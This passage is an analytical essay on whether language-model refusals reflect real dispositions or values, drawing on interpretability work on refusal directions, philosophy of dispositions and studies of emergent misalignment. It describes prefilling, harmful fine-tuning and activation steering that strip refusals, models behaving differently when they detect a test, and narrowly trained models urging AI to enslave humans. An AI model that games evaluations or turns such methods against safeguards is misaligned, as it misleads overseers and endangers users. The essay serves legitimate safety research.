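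Researchers still treat shallow alignment as a feature of current models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes safety training as changing the base model almost exclusively over the first few tokens, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this general claim. Their evidence came from 7-billion-parameter models, and it is less certain how well it describes the largest commercial models of 2026. Qi and colleagues' remedies made Llama 2 more resistant to several of these attacks, which further supports their diagnosis.

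### Recognising harm and refusing

If refusals depend so much on the opening, the model must decide whether to refuse before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for that decision in the activations of three open chat models, two Llama models and Qwen2. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the markers that chat software adds between the request and the answer.

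The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations mostly resembled those for other harmful requests at the first moment, but those for accepted requests by the second. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at first and then those for refused requests. The models seemed to detect whether a request was harmful and then determine separately whether to refuse it.

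Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on a set of plainly worded harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. This fits the other results, but it can't prove that refusals form at the markers, because removing them also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations to see what each signal did. They treated a set of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The difference between the average points for harmful and harmless requests gave them a *direction* for harmfulness, and they found one for refusal in a similar way. Moving the activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests.

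To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Moving Qwen2's activations along the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly" about harmless requests, while moving them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction mainly made words of refusal more likely.

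This separation helps explain what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. After Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful examples, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal for those requests was almost unchanged. They report similar results for the refusal signal, so the training may have mostly changed how these signals affect the words of the answer. Some prompt-based attacks weakened the refusal signal while the model still registered the request as harmful, but persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless.

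The harmfulness signal, which Zhao and colleagues call a "belief", measures only whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. Bai and colleagues' detector had already shown that even a tiny model can separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. The signal is therefore good evidence that a model can still recognise harmful requests after it stops refusing them, but weaker evidence about how much of the harm it understands.

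### One direction or several?

Researchers disagree about how simply models represent refusal internally. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argues that one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing it largely disabled refusals on a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged this account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions that control refusal by optimisation rather than by averaging activations. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found several directions that work independently, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction affects refusal. A direction that switches refusals on and off is therefore not necessarily the only one.

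The view that refusal is a single direction in a model's activations and the view that it is several may both be partly right. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

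Suppressing a direction had a less uniform effect. Without the safety direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. This makes little difference to an attacker, because a model may represent refusal in many ways and still lose most of its safety refusals when someone interferes with one of them.

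*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reached a similar compromise by comparing safety refusals with cases where a model declines because it doesn't know the answer. The two share a dominant direction, and what the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. They describe refusal as a shared commitment to decline, with the model then filling in the details according to the reason. They used a small, carefully matched set of requests, so it is not yet clear whether refusals in long, untidy conversations work the same way.

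## When does behaviour on a test show a disposition?

A test records what a model did, but a claim about its disposition is about what it would do, including in situations that never come up. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to infer dispositions from behaviour, mostly using examples about glass, poison and electrical wire. Their distinctions are useful here because prefilling and fine-tuning both stop refusals but give different kinds of evidence about whether the model had a disposition.

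### Fragile glasses and live wires

The simplest account defines a disposition with an "if" statement. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this *simple conditional analysis*. If this analysis were right, a tester could check directly for a disposition to refuse by sending a harmful request and seeing whether the model refused.

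In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving a live wire, meaning one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a device attached to the wire detects the conductor and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it wouldn't conduct if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live on contact, so a tester would measure a current in a wire that had no disposition to carry one before the test. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish when tested.

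Some critics thought such instant changes too far-fetched to count. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied that many dispositions take time to work, so the change only has to come before the process finishes. For example, a circuit-breaker only has to cut the current before it has lasted long enough to electrocute someone.

Something can also block a disposition without removing it. Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) gave examples, such as a glass in packing material that is still fragile but wouldn't break if someone struck the parcel. Johnston called this *masking*, and Bird called whatever interferes an *antidote*. Bird's *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004) compares finks and antidotes using an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid whenever someone annoys him, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue,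 he is as irascible as before but doesn't show it.

Something can also behave on a test as if it had a disposition it lacks. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would end up broken if someone struck it, because a man who hates styrofoam would hear the noise and tear it apart. A model could similarly refuse for a reason that has little to do with harm. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) cites evidence that leading models can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model that refused harmful requests only when it detected a test could get a perfect score and still comply with those requests in real use.

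### Attempts to repair the account

Lewis kept the "if" statement but added a condition about the thing itself. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its microscopic structure, that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the glass kept that property long enough. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing, not to its surroundings. Lewis illustrates this with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. The disposition to hurt anyone who bothers Willie belongs to the brother.

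Safety filters also raise the question of whether the disposition a test shows belongs to the model. When Jordan tested Claude Opus 5, a separate filter stopped about as many prompts as the model refused. On Lewis's account, the prompts the filter stopped are evidence about the filter or the whole product, but not about the model.

Lewis's condition deals with finks but not with masks, because a packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck. The encyclopedia describes a reply by the philosophers Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis by specifying the stimulus more precisely. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not when struck while packed.

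Bird objects to writing every antidote into the definition. Nobody could list them all, and the longer definition would explain too little. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but not to cobra venom. If a cobra bites someone who has taken dimercaprol, the victim dies because the venom is poisonous. A disposition to kill people *who have taken no antidote to any poison* can't explain this death, because the victim had taken one.

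The claim that a model refuses harmful requests "when nobody is attacking it" has the same weakness. A tendency limited to attack-free conditions can't explain a refusal during a weak attack. The qualifier "under normal conditions" helps only if someone states in advance which conditions are normal, because otherwise anyone can attribute a failure to refuse to abnormal conditions.

Two other philosophers, Manley and Wasserman, drop the single "if" and count cases. On their view, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of striking. Their idea can be written as a weighted average, where *w*(*c*) is the weight of case *c*, and *m*(*c*) is 1 if the glass would break in that case and 0 if it wouldn't:

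$$\text{strength of the disposition} = \sum_c w(c)\,m(c), \qquad \sum_c w(c) = 1$$

This account allows one thing to be more fragile than another, which a plain "if" statement can't express. But it is much like a refusal rate, and somebody still has to choose how much weight each kind of case gets. Suppose a model avoids harmful answers in 99% of ordinary cases and in 43% of cases where someone has already written the start of a harmful answer. If these prefilled cases get 1% of the weight, the disposition's strength is 98.4%. If they get half the weight, it is 71%.

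Such proportions are hard to make sense of, according to the encyclopedia, because the possible cases are infinite and many factors affect their weight. In practice, though, a threat model can supply rough weights. For example, a company can reasonably give prefilling almost no weight if it offers only a chat window, but not if it publishes the model's parameters.

Philosophers haven't settled on a replacement for the simple analysis. In *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser says the conditional approach is widely rejected, but he thinks a revised version of Lewis's account can deal with masking. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. But we don't need a final definition to ask whether an intervention removes a disposition, blocks it or shows how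 narrow it was.

### Is prefilling like packing material?

Prefilling doesn't change a model's parameters. If nobody writes the start of the next answer, the model goes back to refusing, just as the glass would break once out of its box. So prefilling is not a fink, and at first it looks like a mask.

Prefilled words differ from the packing material around a glass. The packing is outside the glass and absorbs the blow, whereas the model could still refuse after the prefilled words by writing "I can't continue", and sometimes does. Prefilling works because the model itself tends to carry on in the direction its text has taken.

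One philosophical theory holds that a person who adds numbers has a simple disposition to follow the rule for addition, and that other dispositions mask it when the person makes a mistake. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this theory because at least some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. A model's tendency to continue its own text is also permanent and intrinsic, so by the same reasoning it is part of how the model is disposed to behave.

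Whether prefilling tests a model's disposition depends on which disposition is meant. It can't test a disposition to *open* with a refusal, because someone else has already written the opening. It does test a disposition to *avoid giving harmful help*, which should still show when the model is given a half-written robbery plan. After the first 20 tokens of such a plan, Llama 2's chat model gave a fully harmful answer more than half the time. This result doesn't count against the first disposition, but it is strong evidence against the second, which is the one that matters to anybody who calls a model harmless.

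A model can write a harmful opening by chance, and prefilling makes this rare situation common enough to study. Someone might still object that the conditions are too strange to be fair, since a plate can be sturdy even if it would crack in liquid nitrogen. This objection is stronger against long or bizarre openings that the model would practically never write.

### Does fine-tuning reveal the model or make a new one?

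Fine-tuning is more like a fink than a mask because it changes the model's parameters. But a finkish disposition vanishes in response to the test itself, whereas people fine-tune a model before they send it a harmful request. Lewis's simpler example of annealing fits better. Glassblowers heat-treat a newly made joint to make it less fragile, so its toughness afterwards doesn't show that it was tough before.

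By this comparison, a fine-tuned model is a different object, and its harmful answers are evidence about its own dispositions, not the original's. This seems right, but it leaves out how little training the change took. How easily a model loses a disposition is a fact about the original model. Lewis discusses compound dispositions of this sort, where an object is disposed both to respond in some way and to lose that disposition. When Meta released it, Llama 2's chat model was disposed both to refuse harmful requests and to stop refusing after a little retraining.

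Fine-tuning also shows what the original model was able to do. Ten examples can't contain the information needed to answer hundreds of new requests about topics such as malware and fraud, so most of that information must already have been in the model. But the fact that the model could answer these requests doesn't show that it was disposed to do so before anyone retrained it.

### The argument from cheap removal

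It is tempting to conclude that refusals were never real dispositions because they were so cheap to remove. Set out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. A small, cheap intervention stopped the models from refusing.
2. An intervention that stops a behaviour removes the disposition behind it.
3. A stable disposition would have survived a small, cheap intervention.

If all three are true, the models had no stable disposition to refuse.

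The first premise is mostly true of the models of 2022 and 2023, but a cheap intervention isn't necessarily a small one. Each training update can alter billions of parameters, even when training on ten examples costs less than 20 cents. A fairer measure of an intervention's size is what else it destroyed. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability after training that removed most of its refusals, so in that sense the change was small.

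The second premise is false for prefilling, which removes nothing. It is uncertain even for fine-tuning, because ten training examples could restore nearly all the refusals Llama 2 had lost.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "stable" means. The philosopher John Doris, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), calls a character trait stable if it shows reliably over repeated trials in *similar* conditions. By that definition, the early models did have a stable disposition to refuse, and a refusal rate of 99% is good evidence of it, but the premise is false, because a trait can show reliably in similar conditions and still not survive a change to whatever has it. If "stable" instead means able to survive retraining, the premise is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion is only that the refusals didn't survive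 retraining.

The argument is therefore evidence against a disposition, but not proof. Refusals are more likely to weaken after training on harmless data if the model had learned a narrow habit than if it avoided harm in general. How much more likely is hard to estimate, because there is no model already known to avoid harm in general that could be given the same training for comparison. The weakening is much clearer evidence against the idea that refusals would last, which was a large part of what readers inferred from a high refusal rate.

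### Breadth, resistance and persistence

A claim that refusals are stable can refer to three properties besides reliability in repeated trials. *Breadth* is the range of situations in which the model refuses. *Resistance* is how well it keeps refusing when someone tries to make it comply. *Persistence* is whether it still refuses after further training. A model can have any one of these and lack another.

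Llama 2's chat model refused broadly, at least across subjects, since it fully complied with almost none of the plainly worded requests in Qi and colleagues' test. But it had little resistance to prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply, and it lost most of its refusals after training on harmful examples.

DeepMind's Sparrow withstood most deliberate attempts to make it break a rule, but its training had not helped with some subjects, such as medical advice. A model's behaviour can vary more between settings than between subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every hazardous task in text but none when it controlled a real robot.

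Refusals can persist through further training without being resistant to attack. Llama 2's chat model kept nearly all its refusals after training on the ORCA dataset, but even before that training, a few prefilled words could get past them. Training the same model on harmful examples had the opposite effect, so persistence has to be defined relative to a particular kind of training. Likewise, breadth and resistance mean little unless the situations and attacks are specified.

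A high score for any one property is therefore weak evidence of the others. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, similarly argues that evaluators' approval of a model's outputs isn't enough to establish alignment. Evidence of a lasting disposition would have to show that it survives disturbances, unfamiliar conditions and changing incentives. Zare cites a precedent from neuroscience, in which researchers pushed the activity in part of a brain away from its usual pattern and saw it drift back. A prefilling test could measure something comparable if testers read the whole answer and recorded whether and how soon the model returned to refusing.

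### Do people have stable characters?

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes one of the best-known experiments in that dispute. In December 1970, 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary each read a short passage and then walked to another building to record a talk based on it. An assistant told some that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

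Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. About half of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim, and some of them stepped over the man in the doorway. The students' answers to questionnaires about religion didn't predict whether they would help.

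The groups were small, and the percentages represent 5 of 8 students, 10 of 22, and 1 of 10. The topic of the talk may also have mattered more than the usual summary of the experiment suggests, since 53% of those speaking on the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 40 people could miss even a fairly large effect.

Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used this and similar experiments to challenge the idea that most people have traits such as compassion or honesty. They argued that a compassionate person should help in many different situations, and that minor details shouldn't make so much difference. Doris accepted that people may have *local* traits, such as honesty in one kind of situation. In the terms used above, he accepted that traits can be reliable but doubted that they are broad. His position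 is sometimes mistaken for the claim that traits don't exist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out that he has repeatedly denied this. Harman's early remarks came closer to that claim, but he later wrote that social psychology doesn't demonstrate that there are no character traits.

One reply is that the students had competing obligations. The late ones were hurrying because someone was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson themselves thought that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop. This is plausible for students who looked anxious after passing the man, but less so for those who apparently hadn't registered that he might need help. It also doesn't explain experiments where the influence is trivial. In one of these, 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up papers, compared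 with 4% of those who hadn't, though later attempts to replicate the result ran into problems.

Another common reply is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought most people avoided wrongdoing for fear of punishment, so the seminary result is consistent with his view. Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, argues that inconsistent behaviour comes from obstacles to reasoning well about what to do, and isn't evidence that people lack traits. The psychologist Walter Mischel looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour changes with the situation. At a summer camp, one child might become aggressive when another child teased him but not when an adult warned him, and another child might do the reverse. Each of these patterns can be stable.

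Mischel's "if–then" profiles describe language models well. A model that refuses a plain request, complies after a prefilled opening and refuses again in the next conversation has a consistent profile, but not a harmless one. The situation can also strongly affect other measures of a model's behaviour. *EigenBench* (2025) gave each of five models five personas and scored the 25 combinations for value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the underlying model for 21%. Those shares depend on the choice of personas and models, just as the effect of hurry depends on how late the students believed they were.

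### Where the comparison with people fails

Each seminary student passed the man in the doorway only once, so the experiment compared different people and can't show that any particular late student would have stopped with more time. Testers can run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times, changing only one condition. If the model refuses without a prefilled opening and complies with one, they have learned how that particular model behaves under both conditions, which Darley and Batson could not learn about any of their students.

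The interventions used on models also differ in kind from the pressures people face. People are often in a hurry, but nobody can write a person's first words and have him continue as if they were his own, or retrain him in minutes. Evidence about human character has never had to show that a trait would survive such interventions. Perhaps nobody's honesty would, but it would be odd to conclude from this that nobody is honest.

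In one philosophical thought experiment, neuroscientists do something close to retraining: they alter the brain of a man called Plum so that he wants to kill another man and decides to do it. People tend to hold manipulated agents less responsible, especially when somebody manipulated them on purpose, according to studies summarised in the encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology. Responsibility isn't the same as character, but presumably few people would take the killing as evidence of what Plum was like before the operation. That is a reason for caution about treating a model's behaviour after deliberate training on harmful examples as evidence of what it was like before.

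The Plum case is a poor guide to what happened when researchers fine-tuned models on everyday instructions, because nobody was trying to make those models harmful. A better human comparison is someone who takes an ordinary two-week customer service course and comes out willing to plan bank robberies. Most people would wonder how deep that person's honesty had been before the course.

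## Do easily removed refusals show that a model holds no values?

No, but if refusals are easily removed, most of the reason for thinking they came from values is gone. People can hold a value weakly or fail to act on it, and something similar might be true of a model. Philosophers also disagree about what holding a value involves, and a refusal test is relevant to only some of their accounts.

### What holding a value might involve

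The least demanding account looks only at choices, so someone values safety if they reliably choose the safer option when safety is at stake. Economists call preferences that show up in choices *revealed preferences*. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes these from values. A person who always takes the stairs, for example, may value their health or may just be afraid of lifts.

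Other accounts therefore focus on the reasons for a refusal. If a locksmith refuses to open a safe because it would help a thief, the locksmith should agree once the customer proves that they own the safe, but not because a thief asks more politely.

Values also have to be weighed against each other. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, and that each counts but can give way to a stronger one. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Value Benchmark* that the usual aim of making assistants helpful, honest and harmless has this structure, because the three can conflict.

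The philosopher Harry Frankfurt focused on what people want to want. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away, whereas someone who values loyalty is usually glad to be loyal. The most demanding account adds that valuing something requires conscious concern, so avoiding harm reflects a value only if harm matters to whoever is avoiding it.

| Account | What a model would have to do | What a refusal test can show |
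|---|---|---|
| Consistent choice | Avoid harmful help in many situations | A good deal, if testers vary the situations |
| Sensitivity to reasons | Change its answer when the harm changes, but not when only the wording does | Something, if testers use matched pairs of requests |
| Weighing | Balance harm against other values, such as helpfulness | Something, if harm and benefit both vary |
| Endorsement | Want to be a model that avoids harm | Very little |
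| Conscious concern | Feel that harm matters | Nothing |

The tests of 2022 and 2023 mostly checked whether a model chose consistently, and only in a narrow range of situations. Later tests using matched pairs of prompts have given some discouraging results. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered or refused the same question depending on how it was worded.

Testers can ask a model whether it endorses its own refusals, but training shapes that answer too.

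### Refusals as a surface policy

The simplest view is that refusals are a learned habit with no value behind them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière makes much of the case for it. His *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) argues that RLHF and similar methods are shallow in two ways. They leave a model's unwanted abilities in place and only make them harder to reach, and they teach it how to respond to particular kinds of request. A model that has learned to refuse help with a bomb will probably refuse help with a missile, but it may not handle a prompt in which harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness. Millière thinks an ordinary language model has no way to weigh the two, so its answer depends on which norm the wording makes more prominent.

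People also give in to this kind of pressure. A con artist might pose as a colleague with an urgent deadline, so that an employee's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect confidential information. But Millière argues that people resist much better than models because they can stop and consider which duty matters more in the case at hand. They are worst at this when rushed or overloaded, and can improve with training.

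Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like deliberation. Millière sets four minimum requirements for the real thing:

1. The model reliably notices when norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations.
2. It judges accurately how relevant and how strong each norm is in the case at hand.
3. It resolves the conflict by explicitly weighing the considerations.
4. It acts on the result.

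DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, sometimes flagged a safety concern in its written reasoning and then included the harmful content in its answer anyway. In other cases, it refused in its answer after writing out the dangerous details in its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 resisted the most effective attacks on one benchmark better than the older GPT-4o did, but 28% of them still succeeded. Millière was more hopeful about training models to reason explicitly about safety rules, which OpenAI had begun to do.

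The main objection is that someone can fail to resolve a conflict between values and still hold those values. The employee who helps the con artist may care a great deal about confidentiality. Millière's argument is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at weighing conflicting values, but his examples come from only a few models, and he deliberately takes no position on what it would mean for a model to have moral values.

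### Do models pick up the value or the style?

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested something closer to values themselves. They showed a model a series of choices by an imaginary user, in which a value was always paired with a superficial feature. The user might always pick a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that puts justice first. They then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would pick the informal assistant that avoids harm or the formal one that puts justice first.

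Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time across more than 100,000 answers. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the models were systematically following the style. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features.

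The score was almost the same whether a model was given 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices. This is expected because the value and the style predicted every choice equally well, so extra examples gave no information about which one mattered to the user. The 30% therefore measures the models' default interpretation when the choices fit both explanations.

Refusal training may have left a similar ambiguity. If nearly all the harmful requests in the training data also looked harmful, a model would have earned the same reward whether it learned to refuse harmful requests or harmful-looking ones. A model biased towards visible features would then learn to refuse based on appearance. This is only an analogy, because the models in the benchmark learned from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters.

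The benchmark measures how well a model guesses someone else's values, not what its own values are. A doctor can misjudge why a patient prefers one clinic to another and still care about patients. The benchmark also doesn't show that people would do better. In a related check, human participants matched the user's choice in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well when told which values the options represented, so they could recognise a value but tended not to infer it. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

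*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) directly studied the effect of style on refusals. Zhang had a language model turn twelve safety rules into several training sets, each with 100 refusals and 30 harmless answers. In one set, the refusals followed a plain list of rules. In another, they expressed the same rules as the faith of an assistant in an invented religion. A third kept the commitments but replaced the religion and all talk of identity with short, direct, professional wording.

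Zhang trained three small models on each set and sent them 320 requests for harmful or otherwise disallowed material. Their average refusal rate was 56.0% before this training, 59.4% after the plain rules, 62.7% after the religious version and 75.1% after the direct version. In a further set, Zhang replaced 20 of the harmless answers with ones in which the assistant described its own worldview and commitments. Models trained on this set refused 60.4% of the requests, slightly less than after the religious version without those answers.

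The wording of the examples mattered more than the identity they professed, which fits a surface policy better than a conviction about who the assistant is. If refusals came from such a conviction, one might expect the examples full of conviction to work best. But every set taught the same rules and increased refusals on average, so the direct version may just have taught the rules more clearly. That wouldn't necessarily make what the model learned shallower. Zhang also cautions that larger models might make better use of the religious material.

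### Refusals that nobody trained directly

If refusals were only a habit, a model should need training to refuse each kind of request. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) tested this by teaching a model moral views without training it on any refusals based on them.

The experiment used Catholic views because few chatbots on the web decline to argue for contraception, whereas assistants' usual refusals, such as declining to help with a bomb, are common there. A base model has read many of these usual refusals, so it may refuse such requests without any moral training.

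1a3orn trained a base model with 12 billion parameters on 6,000 examples. Ordinary questions and answers made up 45% of them, and another 45% were answers from a Catholic point of view on subjects such as baptism and abortion. The remaining 10% were refusals with no moral content, such as refusals to answer questions that were gibberish or needed live information. The trained model refused about 80% of roughly 40 requests that a strict Catholic might object to, but only 8% of 40 unrelated requests.

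Without the non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the objectionable requests and dodged or half-answered another 17%. When asked why abortion is good, it said that abortion is not good and then listed supporters' reasons. It had learned to state the moral view but apparently had not learned that an assistant can refuse. 1a3orn suggests that a model trained to answer everything is imitating an unusually compliant person, who wouldn't refuse on principle either.

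The web contains many examples of Catholics objecting to things, so the model could have been copying them. To test this, 1a3orn invented a religion that worships grass and forbids single-crop lawns and single-grain bread. After training on 12,000 examples, half of them about this religion, the model refused about 60% of requests that went against it. Some of the failures were mistakes about doctrine, as when the model gave a recipe for single-grain bread and praised it as a way of honouring the religion.

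These results can support the idea that a model's stated principles affect what it does, which is part of what people mean by holding a value. They can also support the more modest reading that the model has learned to write like a believer, since believers in any religion tend to refuse to mock it or break its rules. The tests were small, another language model judged the answers, and the requests were plainly worded, so the results don't show whether these refusals would be harder to remove than others.

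1a3orn argues that language models can sometimes acquire "something like actual moral beliefs", but that many refusals by commercial assistants probably have no ethical basis, because companies train the assistants on a mixture of legal caution, safety policy and real ethics. On this view, early refusals could have been rote even though different training might have produced something closer to moral beliefs.

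### Values that belong to a character

Perhaps the values belong to a character that the model portrays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic compare a language model to an author. To predict text written by and about people, a base model has to learn how different kinds of people think and talk. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes. They think it is risky to attribute values to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described the behaviour of chat assistants as role play.

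This view makes good sense of prefilling. The words already on the page are evidence about who is speaking, and the model continues accordingly. Suppose the model gives a 99% chance that the speaker is a careful assistant, who would begin a robbery plan once in 1,000 times, and a 1% chance that it is a reckless one, who would do so nine times in ten. If somebody writes the beginning of a plan, the chance that the speaker is the careful assistant becomes

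$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.10$$

In this invented example, a few words have made the reckless character nine times as likely as the careful one. Marks and colleagues describe a real case where prefilling seems to have drawn on a stock character. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. Claude's later training is very unlikely to have rewarded this goal, but it is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

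On this view, removing refusals shows that the model can portray a character other than the Assistant, just as a novelist can write a villain as well as a hero. The removal therefore doesn't show that the Assistant has no values.

Anthropic has built part of its training around a character that fits the accounts of values involving reasons, weighing and endorsement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want Claude to have "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the judgement to apply it. They generally prefer this to strict rules, and they explain the rules they do set so that Claude can understand and ideally agree with the reasons.

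They also worry that training a model to follow a rule can teach it something unintended. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that wouldn't help the person, it might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Training a model to give stock refusals could plausibly have the same effect.

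The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic wants, but not of what Claude values. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Outsiders have little other evidence. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

The biggest objection to the character view is that people who rely on an assistant need to know what the whole system will do, and a careful character offers little protection if five words can replace it with a reckless one. The view is also hard to test, because almost any answer would fit some character. Marks and colleagues accept that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour counts for or against their model. They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour or whether the underlying model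 could have goals of its own.

### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Some of the best evidence that a model's traits are connected comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task made models broadly misaligned. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, in *Emergent Misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues described further experiments in 2026, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

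The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. In conversations unrelated to code, it also began to give malicious advice and to claim that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none before the training. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

The apparent motive seems to matter. The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model learns about the Assistant's character from each kind of example. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request is only being helpful.

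Betley and colleagues also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with such requests but didn't become broadly malicious, whereas the models trained on insecure code did become broadly malicious, even though they typically still refused explicit harmful requests.

This comparison is the most relevant result in these experiments to the question of values. If refusals came from a general concern about harm, removing them should have made the models' other conduct worse, and damaging that conduct should have removed the refusals. In these models the two were largely separate. Whether a model still refuses therefore doesn't show whether it has kept whatever made it decent in other conversations.

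Emergent misalignment can look like evidence of deep values, since a narrow change spreads most easily when many behaviours depend on something shared, such as a character. If a model can have a bad character, its earlier good behaviour may also have come from a character rather than from thousands of separate habits. Other researchers have found patterns in models' activations that behave like such a shared cause. Strengthening these patterns increases the harmful behaviour, and weakening them reduces it.

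Emergent misalignment can also look like evidence against a model having values, since values that training on a few thousand flawed programs can overturn are not very deep. Betley and colleagues found that base models, which had no safety training to lose, became misaligned in a similar way, so the effect can't just be the loss of values that safety training had put there. They also found that GPT-4o gave more harmful answers when asked to format them like code, as in its training, whereas we would not expect a person's malice to depend on the format of their answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the damage was uneven across questions, and that a model's activations before the narrow training could partly predict how it would answer each question afterwards.

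### Real values with weak roots

A defender of early models could accept that their refusals were easy to remove and still reasonably argue that the models weakly valued avoiding harm. Similarly, a teenager who became a vegetarian last week may be sincere but still eat meat at the first barbecue.

The best evidence that a model's values are weakly rooted rather than absent is that something often survives the loss of refusals. Fine-tuned models can still detect that a request is harmful, and ten training examples restored nearly all of Llama 2's refusals. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar partial recovery from emergent misalignment. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted its activations along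 an honesty direction taken from the model before that training, which cut the share to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

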